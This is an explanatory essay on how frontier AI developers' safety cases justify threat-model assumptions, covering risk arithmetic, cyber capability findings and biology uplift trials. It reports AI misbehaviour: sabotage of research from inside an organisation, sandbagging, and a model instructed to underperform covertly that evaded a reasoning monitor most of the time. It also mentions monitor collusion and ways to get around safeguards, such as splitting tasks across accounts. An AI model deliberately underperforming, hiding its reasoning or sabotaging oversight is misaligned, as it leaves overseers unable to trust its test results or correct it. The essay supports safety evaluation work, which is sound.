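# How frontier AI developers' safety cases justify their threat-model assumptions

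## What a safety case is and where threat models enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to build the system or switch it on. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to write similar documents. These address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or tampering with research meant to keep later models safe.

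Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the developer has to show. In their illustrative sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the system meets the objective. Evidence is whatever supports the claims, such as test results or reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer carries the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. Showing that it ran the best available tests is therefore not enough, and the developer must also show that the system is safe enough.

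Every safety case also contains assumptions, which are claims that the argument relies on without fully proving them. For example, Buhl and colleagues include an assumption about time in their sketch, which allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around the model. Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. An assumption is critical if its failure would overturn the conclusion or lower confidence in it. An assumption becomes a doctrine when its holders treat it as settled whatever the evidence.

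Many critical assumptions in AI safety cases are part of the threat model, which describes how harm could come about. A threat model has five parts. The first is the actor, which is the person, group, state or AI system that does the harm. The second is the pathway, which is the specific sequence of steps from the AI model's capability or behaviour to the harm. The third is the missing ability, which is whatever the actor cannot do today but might manage with the AI model. The fourth and fifth are the size of the harm and its likelihood.

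Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, includes most of these parts in its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In this one, the actor is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The pathway runs from designing the agent through testing and formulation to dissemination. The harm is an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The missing ability is the knowledge of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic describes this expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons, so the definition includes an empirical claim. If the real barrier is materials, money or the will to try,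 a model could cross the threshold and add little risk.

The actor can also be the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's first under its current policy, treats sabotage as a separate threat, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The questions are whether the model has a reason to do this, intended or accidental, whether it has the opportunity, and whether anyone would notice, rather than whether it gives a human an ability they lack.

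### From nuclear plants to AI

Histories of the safety case usually start with British nuclear regulation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, an operator needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and a written safety case became part of getting and keeping one. Buhl and colleagues give a broader history that covers energy, petrochemicals and transport. Assurance in those sectors traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push operators to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. It later spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but some critics think they create false assurance.

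Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the method its first detailed form for advanced AI. They propose six steps:

1. Define the whole collection of models, software and people that the developer wants to deploy, and the setting.
2. Turn "this will not cause a catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, for example that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the company's servers.
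3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as that the weights are secure against human thieves.
4. Divide the collection into smaller subsystems.
5. Assess what each subsystem could do alone.
6. Assess what subsystems could do in combination.

Threat models come in at step 2. The later steps show only that the outcomes listed there will not happen, so they do not analyze any outcome missing from the list.

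Clymer and colleagues also sort the arguments a developer can make into four types. An inability argument is that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that, although the model might do it, other measures would stop it. Trustworthiness arguments rest on the model's reliable behaviour, and deference arguments rest on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these arguments in roughly that order as models grew stronger. Safety engineers have since joined the discussion, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases.

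Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a company's standing policy for all its frontier models. Frameworks came first, and they typically list capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with each. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case needs more than evidence that a model falls below every threshold, because that only shows the company followed its own policy. The case must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough, and that explanation has to come from a threat model.

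### What the main developers publish

Anthropic comes closest to publishing safety cases on a schedule. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect in February 2026 and version 3.4 in July. Versions before 3.0 committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at each threshold "should make a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

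Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. The report must set out the company's threat models and the criteria used to choose them, the evidence about each AI model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what other developers and existing tools already pose), it must also analyse its competitors and the benefits. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

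The February report covers four threat models and describes the AI's role, the potential size of the harm and its likelihood for each. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research very low. It rated the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, and called that threat model inherently uncertain. In May, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the novel-weapons threshold to fit the threat model better.

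More important for judging such documents, Anthropic added a claim about its own threat modeling between February and August. In February, its four numbered claims about sabotage all concerned the model: its likely goals, how it behaved in tests, whether it could undermine those tests, and how much it could reason out of sight. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has eight claims about misalignment. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to assess them without being noticed. Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Because this is now a numbered claim, a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it.

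A developer can base a threshold decision on evidence other than tests of an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

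OpenAI's main document is its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five criteria a risk must meet to be worth preparing for in advance: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories met them (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Abilities that did not yet meet them, such as deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, went onto a research list. A model that reaches the "High" threshold could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" could open new pathways and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat model for each category, according to METR's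 comparison of twelve companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the same committee recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, where it rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

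Safety cases arrived separately, in late September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered guidelines for structured safety documents that a company should write before it continues a frontier training run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. Several senior managers review each case, and any of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with new containment measures and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there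 to the public.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison in December 2025. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, and the company reports on them in documents that accompany its models. Google DeepMind is unusually direct about how it sets these thresholds. Its staff first identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. They then define each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths, so a path they did not foresee has no threshold.

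All three companies also have to choose a baseline for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available resources. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for weapons is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore show large uplift against one baseline and modest uplift against another.

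### A toy safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model to the public for a year and has to argue that the model will not help cause a biological attack. A very short inability argument, using an invented case and numbers, might run as follows.

| Line | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only people who might succeed because of the model are individuals with basic science training. | Threat model |
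| 2 | What stops them today is that they cannot fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. | Threat model |
| 3 | The model cannot fix such procedures either: it failed all 200 troubleshooting questions. | Test results |
| 4 | Nobody will get more out of the model during the year than the testers did. | Partly test results, partly threat model |
| 5 | So the release will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. | Follows from lines 1 to 4 |

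Only line 3 rests on test results alone. For line 4, the testers can train the model further on good answers and show that it still fails, but the line also depends on a claim about how hard a real attacker would try and with which tools. Lines 1 and 2 concern people and laboratories, so scores on the questions cannot support or refute them. The developer has to gather separate evidence for these, from past plots or from experiments in which novices attempt laboratory work.

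A full inability argument has the same structure. Clymer and colleagues give it six premises. One is the test result that the model fails a set of proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. The others include that the testers found the strategies an attacker would use, that a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies, and that the testers are competitive with attackers at thinking up strategies. Clymer and colleagues say the last of these may be difficult to justify, because no team will think of everything.

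Let *p* be the probability that lines 1 and 2 cover the way an attack would really happen, and let *r* be the yearly risk that the AI model adds if they do not. If the tests are perfect, so that the covered pathway carries no risk, the remaining risk is (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* at 90 per cent and *r* at one in a thousand, that is one in ten thousand a year, a thousand times the ceiling in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To get under the ceiling with the same *r*, the developer would need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure of the threat model.

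The perfect score does not raise *p*. A model that cannot troubleshoot laboratory work will fail the 200 questions whether the likely attacker is a novice who needs that help or a trained microbiologist who wants the model for something else. A threat model can also overstate the danger. If novices fail mainly because they cannot get the materials, a model that answers every question correctly may add little danger, and a developer who holds it back gives up its benefits for almost no gain in safety. Another 200 troubleshooting questions would not reveal the mistake in either case.

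## Finding the assumptions a safety case depends on

A reviewer can find mistakes of this kind by working backwards from the conclusion. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the conclusion in full, including who will use the model, for how long, and how much risk is acceptable.
2. List everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow, including definitions, footnotes and the links between claims.
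3. Deny each item in turn while keeping the others, and check whether the conclusion survives.
4. For each item whose denial matters, note what type of assumption it is, whether the developer stated it, and what evidence supports it.

Specific denials work best at step 3. In the toy case, "the attacker is not a novice" gives a reviewer little to check, but "the attacker is a trained microbiologist who can already fix failed procedures" overturns the conclusion. Some denials have little effect. For example, the conclusion would probably still hold if the model had answered three of the 200 questions correctly.

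Step 2 is harder, because a missing premise often sits in the link between two claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example argument about hacking that makes these links visible. It mainly uses two kinds of link. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, such as replacing "the model is bad at finding security flaws" with "the model fails this set of tests". This works only if the tests resemble the real task. A reviewer can therefore ask what a decomposition leaves out, or how a substitute claim differs from the original. The toy case makes an unstated substitution by assuming that a model which fails written questions about laboratory work would also fail to help someone in a laboratory.

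Goemans and colleagues use "defeater" to mean a specific reason a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each defeater, listing the reason for raising it, the assumption behind it and its severity. The record matters most when a developer dismisses a defeater, since a later reviewer can then check why.

A premise can also be false without doing any harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is strictly untrue but true enough for the decision at hand. For example, treating all attackers of one skill level as identical might be accurate enough for a small trial but too crude for a worldwide release. When they tried their method on a fictional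 robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, they found that searching for such simplifications was one of the two most valuable additions to normal safety-case practice.

The table sorts assumptions into six types. Most of the examples come from Goemans and colleagues, and the one on access comes from Clymer and colleagues.

| Type | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
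| Actors | Who would try, and with what skill and money | The attacker is a technical non-expert |
| Pathways | The steps that lead to harm | The attack resembles attacks that defenders already know |
| Access | Who can use, copy or alter the model | Companies that may train the model further will obey the terms of service |
| Model behaviour | What the model does in tests and in use | The model does its best in tests |
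| Environment | Conditions outside the model | Monitoring will catch a new kind of attack in time |
| Baseline | What people can do without the model | Testers know how an apprentice would score with only internet search |

The types need different evidence, and tests of the model bear mainly on its behaviour.

Developers often leave assumptions unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50 per cent for how clearly it set out its assumptions, because the framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not list them. The evaluation suggests that an argument based on automated monitoring should list its assumptions, for example that the model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reasons, that the human testers are skilled enough, and that the monitor does not collude with the model it watches.

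### The cyber inability template, from top to bottom

When Goemans and colleagues published their template in 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments, many of them implicit. The template makes one such argument explicit. Its top claim is that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk.

They first split that claim into domains such as cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The split assumes that the list of domains is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. They expect developers to rely on outside assessors here.

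Goemans and colleagues then split cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. This list is complete by definition, so they reasonably offer no evidence that it is. But the novel category contains every attack that nobody can describe in advance, and no test covers it. For these attacks, the safety case relies on a promise to monitor for new ones, revise the case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could occur faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its model.

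Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about novel attacks has evidence but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Trying to write the argument reveals an unstated but critical assumption about the environment, that the first novel attack will be small or slow. Monitoring detects an attack only once it has begun, so it can keep the risk acceptable only if this assumption holds.

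For conventional attacks, the next step is to define risk scenarios, each with an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers must evaluate at least the "easiest" scenarios, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumption would fail if a model were too unreliable to guide a beginner but saved an experienced attacker weeks on one difficult step, because the model would pass the evaluation and still be dangerous. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer working from public sources may not know every easy scenario.

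The scenarios contain another assumption that does not appear in the diagram. They define uplift as a rise from one skill level to the next, so a model that lets an attacker launch a hundred times as many attacks at the same skill level would also pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their suggestions for further research, which is one reason to read a safety case to the end before listing its premises.

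The scenarios then become proxy tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises where the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The argument assumes that a model that fails these exercises would also fail against real infrastructure. It also assumes that the testers set the pass mark correctly, which requires knowing how real non-experts and apprentices would score without the model. Experiments can help estimate those scores, although volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. The testers may also favour exercises that the model does badly on, since their employer wants to release it.

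The last step goes from proxy tasks to test results, and assumes that a low score means low ability. But the testers may have lacked the prompts, tools or extra training needed to draw out what the model can do. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues assume there is no other important cause of a misleadingly low score, and thought current models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

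That judgement is now out of date. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told its newest model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model was following instructions, the result shows an ability to sandbag covertly rather than a tendency to do so. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. A developer who used the template today would need real evidence for a premise that needed almost none in 2024.

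### Putting numbers on the assumptions

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. A basic risk formula is enough to show which premises matter most:

yearly risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The developer works out the risk twice, once with the model and once without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds. The choice of baseline determines what conditions the developer assumes when working out the risk without the model.

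Suppose amateur hackers attack power companies 50 times a year. Each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success without the model and a 0.6 per cent chance with it, and each success causes $100 million of damage. The developer considers it acceptable to add up to $50 million a year of risk. All these numbers are invented.

| What changes | Risk without the model | Risk with the model | Added risk |
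|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $30m | $20m |
| Chance of success with the model is 0.9%, not 0.6% | $10m | $45m | $35m |
| 500 attempts a year, not 50 | $100m | $300m | $200m |
| A success does $1bn of damage, not $100m | $100m | $300m | $200m |
| Attempts rise to 500 only because the model exists | $10m | $300m | $290m |
| Both attempts and damage are ten times higher | $1bn | $3bn | $2bn |

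Testing the model informs only the estimate of the chance of success, and does so through proxy tasks. The figures for the number of attempts and the damage are guesses about people and power grids. The release would still be acceptable if the true chance of success with the model were 50% higher than the testers thought, but not if the number of attempts or the damage were ten times the guess. If the number of attempts were a tenth of the guess, the added risk would be only $2 million.

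*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same method to a real question, the risk that someone acting alone causes an epidemic. Its formula has six factors, and Righetti rates the evidence for each.

| Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of people with the relevant education and money | High |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Low |
| Share who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection | Medium |
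| Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low |
| Deaths if it does | High, from natural pandemics |

Righetti specifies in advance which test results would change which factors. One such result is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. Another is a study in which expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. If a future AI system produced both results and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. These estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping 90 per cent ranges of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI system and 0.15 to about 13 per cent with it.

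Part of the increase comes from a factor that neither study would measure. Righetti assumes that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI improved their chances. By the report's central estimates, the risk with AI would be about two-fifths lower without that doubling. The evidence on willingness is poor. For science graduates, past attempts with unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, a comparison with assassination attempts suggests about 0.1, and some surveyed forecasters gave figures as high as 100. Righetti discounts the highest answers and uses 0.03.

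The model also shows that denying premises one at a time can understate the risk. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year. A reviewer should therefore repeat step 3 with pairs of assumptions that could plausibly fail together, as these two could.

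Righetti asked six experts and five skilled forecasters for their own numbers, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. They had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be. The exercise is still useful because anyone who disagrees with the total can identify which factor they dispute.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

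An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which can happen well before anyone shows that the model has it. Developers have tended to respond by treating the model as if it had reached the threshold and adding the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, applying stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

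OpenAI faced the same situation in cybersecurity with Astra. Its framework rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

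Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Doubt about the inability argument was still enough for OpenAI to tighten network access and the protection of the model's weights, extend monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

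In its final classification on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold. By then the company had retired its capture-the-flag tests, the kind of proxy task in the 2024 template, because they had become too easy to distinguish between models. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this version, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

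OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it any ideas or directions. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections. Breaking into the official release took another 12 hours, and breaking into the kernel took less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself at once, so the difference between their result and Irregular's may partly reflect effort. Concluding from a few successes that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems still takes judgement. One working attack proves that a model can do something, while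 a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. OpenAI itself describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, which is enough for a finding of danger but a serious problem for an argument that a model lacks a capability.

After the classification, the case for releasing Astra had to rest on safeguards, so it needed a new list of assumptions. OpenAI now had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without permission. One piece of evidence on malicious users is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To use that figure in a safety case, a developer has to assume that real attackers' methods resemble those in the tests, and that the other safeguards catch enough of what gets through. The system card lists several ways attackers might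 get around the safeguards, such as splitting a task across accounts or taking over a trusted user's account.

In biology, OpenAI kept Astra at the lower High level as a precaution, without concluding that the model is dangerous. Astra exceeded the company's marks on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, but two of those three may have become too easy, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion. Its biology safeguards rest on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Anthropic similarly assumes that an attacker would need months of guidance. If one or two good answers were enough, blocking most of an attacker's questions would give far less protection.

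## Testing assumptions about who would misuse a model and what they lack

An attacker who needs months of guidance does not already know how to do the work. For biological weapons, the most studied case, developers mostly assume that this person has basic technical training, such as a science degree, but lacks specialist knowledge that a model could supply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, sets out six member companies' thresholds, all of which include some version of this assumption. The companies agree less about whether to measure help for trained biologists, and they leave how much help counts as "significant" to judgement.

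A reviewer can dispute this assumption by arguing that the attacker might be someone else, or that something other than knowledge might hold the attacker back. The main rival view is that the obstacle is hands-on skill, which researchers often call tacit knowledge, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye and knowing the tricks that written instructions leave out. If this view is right, a model could greatly improve a novice's plan and still add little risk.

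When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it was uncertain how much laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it could not easily translate test results into real-world risk, citing disagreement over tacit knowledge and uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skill.

### Written plans and the 2.8 threshold

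The first controlled studies looked only at planning and found little effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed four early studies. In the first, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers warned that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they hadn't tested what the students could do with the internet alone. The research organisation RAND added that comparison with 45 people, and OpenAI did so with 100, half of them biologists with doctorates. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists as not significant.

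Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about existing models. This was fair for models of GPT-4's generation, but applying it to later models requires new tests. They also argued that planning is only an early stage of an attack, since the attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill, and they asked for studies of the whole process. That argument does not depend on how good the models are at planning.

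Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 gave a different result from the early studies. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
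|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant in the trial made critical failures, but those with Claude made fewer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the result as an update to the RAND study, which had used models from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial of this kind.

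Anthropic had set two thresholds for the trial. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The company attributes both to a "threat analysis" but does not show the calculation, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions about how many attackers there would be, how often they would succeed without the model, or how much harm they would do.

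Under the risk formula from the previous section, a developer that sets a limit of 2.8 accepts an added risk of up to 1.8 times the existing risk, if the model changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Whether that is tolerable depends on the existing risk. With Righetti's central estimate of a 0.15 per cent yearly chance that someone acting alone causes an epidemic, the limit would allow a rise to 0.42 per cent. Anthropic may have used quite different figures. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published the same month, the company stated that real-world statistics are not good enough to quantify this risk, so the 2.8 is probably best read as a judgement expressed as a number.

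A rubric score also may not belong in such a formula. A plan that earns 63 per cent of the marks does not have a 63 per cent chance of working, and one critical failure might ruin it. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attempts, and said it used a similar limit anyway to be conservative. The choice is conservative if models help more with planning than with laboratory work, as the evidence so far suggests.

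With a group this small, the ratio could easily have come out differently. It would have reached 2.8 if the people with Opus 4 had averaged 70 per cent, which is well within the range Anthropic reported, or if their scores had stayed the same and the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent rather than 25. No model could have reached the upper mark in this trial, because five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too.

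Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the capability, so it gave the model stronger safeguards as a precaution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models for three days, also noted substantially increased risk in parts of the pathway, although Opus 4 still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of the capability, and 0.72 on another, in a middle range that called for more testing. Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, kept the lighter safeguards.

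A separate virology test had already stopped affecting these decisions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote its multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology, many of which include images. Anthropic set its threshold at the 22.1 per cent that experts averaged on questions in their own speciality. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had scored 39.7 per cent, and every model in the comparison beat the experts. Anthropic declared the test saturated and continued to report scores only to track the trend. A model could therefore pass the threshold and keep the lighter safeguards, as Sonnet 4 did. This is defensible if the questions were a poor measure of danger, but in that case a low score would not have been strong evidence of safety either.

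Anthropic developed the threat model in consultation with Deloitte and SecureBio, among others, and both later helped test it. Deloitte graded the planning trial and questioned the models, and SecureBio supplied the virology test. Their expertise is relevant, but if they share a mistaken belief about what stops attackers, the tests are likely to reflect it.

Anthropic now also relies on the planning trial for claims about models that were not tested in it. In February 2026, it reported the Opus 4 result again for Claude Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide which safeguards to apply, because a stronger model gets the stronger set anyway. But it does not measure how much the stronger model could help a novice if the safeguards failed.

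Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a planning trial to support a narrower claim. The trial compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3, on a plan for reconstructing a virus. The Beam group scored lower, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the baseline was another AI model, the result bears only on marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds beyond that of Kimi K3. Both models could still give novices a large advantage over using the internet alone.

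### From the plan to the laboratory

To find out whether novices lack knowledge or hands-on skill, researchers have to test them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without those companies' safety classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous content). Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

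The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

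So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 per cent completion without AI and 27 per cent with it, both much too high.

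The trial was better able to detect a rise of 10 percentage points, which Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, treats as a reason to raise the risk estimate. In this trial, a rise of that size would slightly less than triple the odds, and the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes it less likely that mid-2025 models have an effect that large, but does not rule it out.

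Not all of the trial's results support the hands-on-skill view. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging their health by eye, so the researchers had expected novices to struggle with it. Yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group and 68.8 per cent of the AI group managed it. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, both groups also did surprisingly well, so Anthropic found no evidence of uplift.

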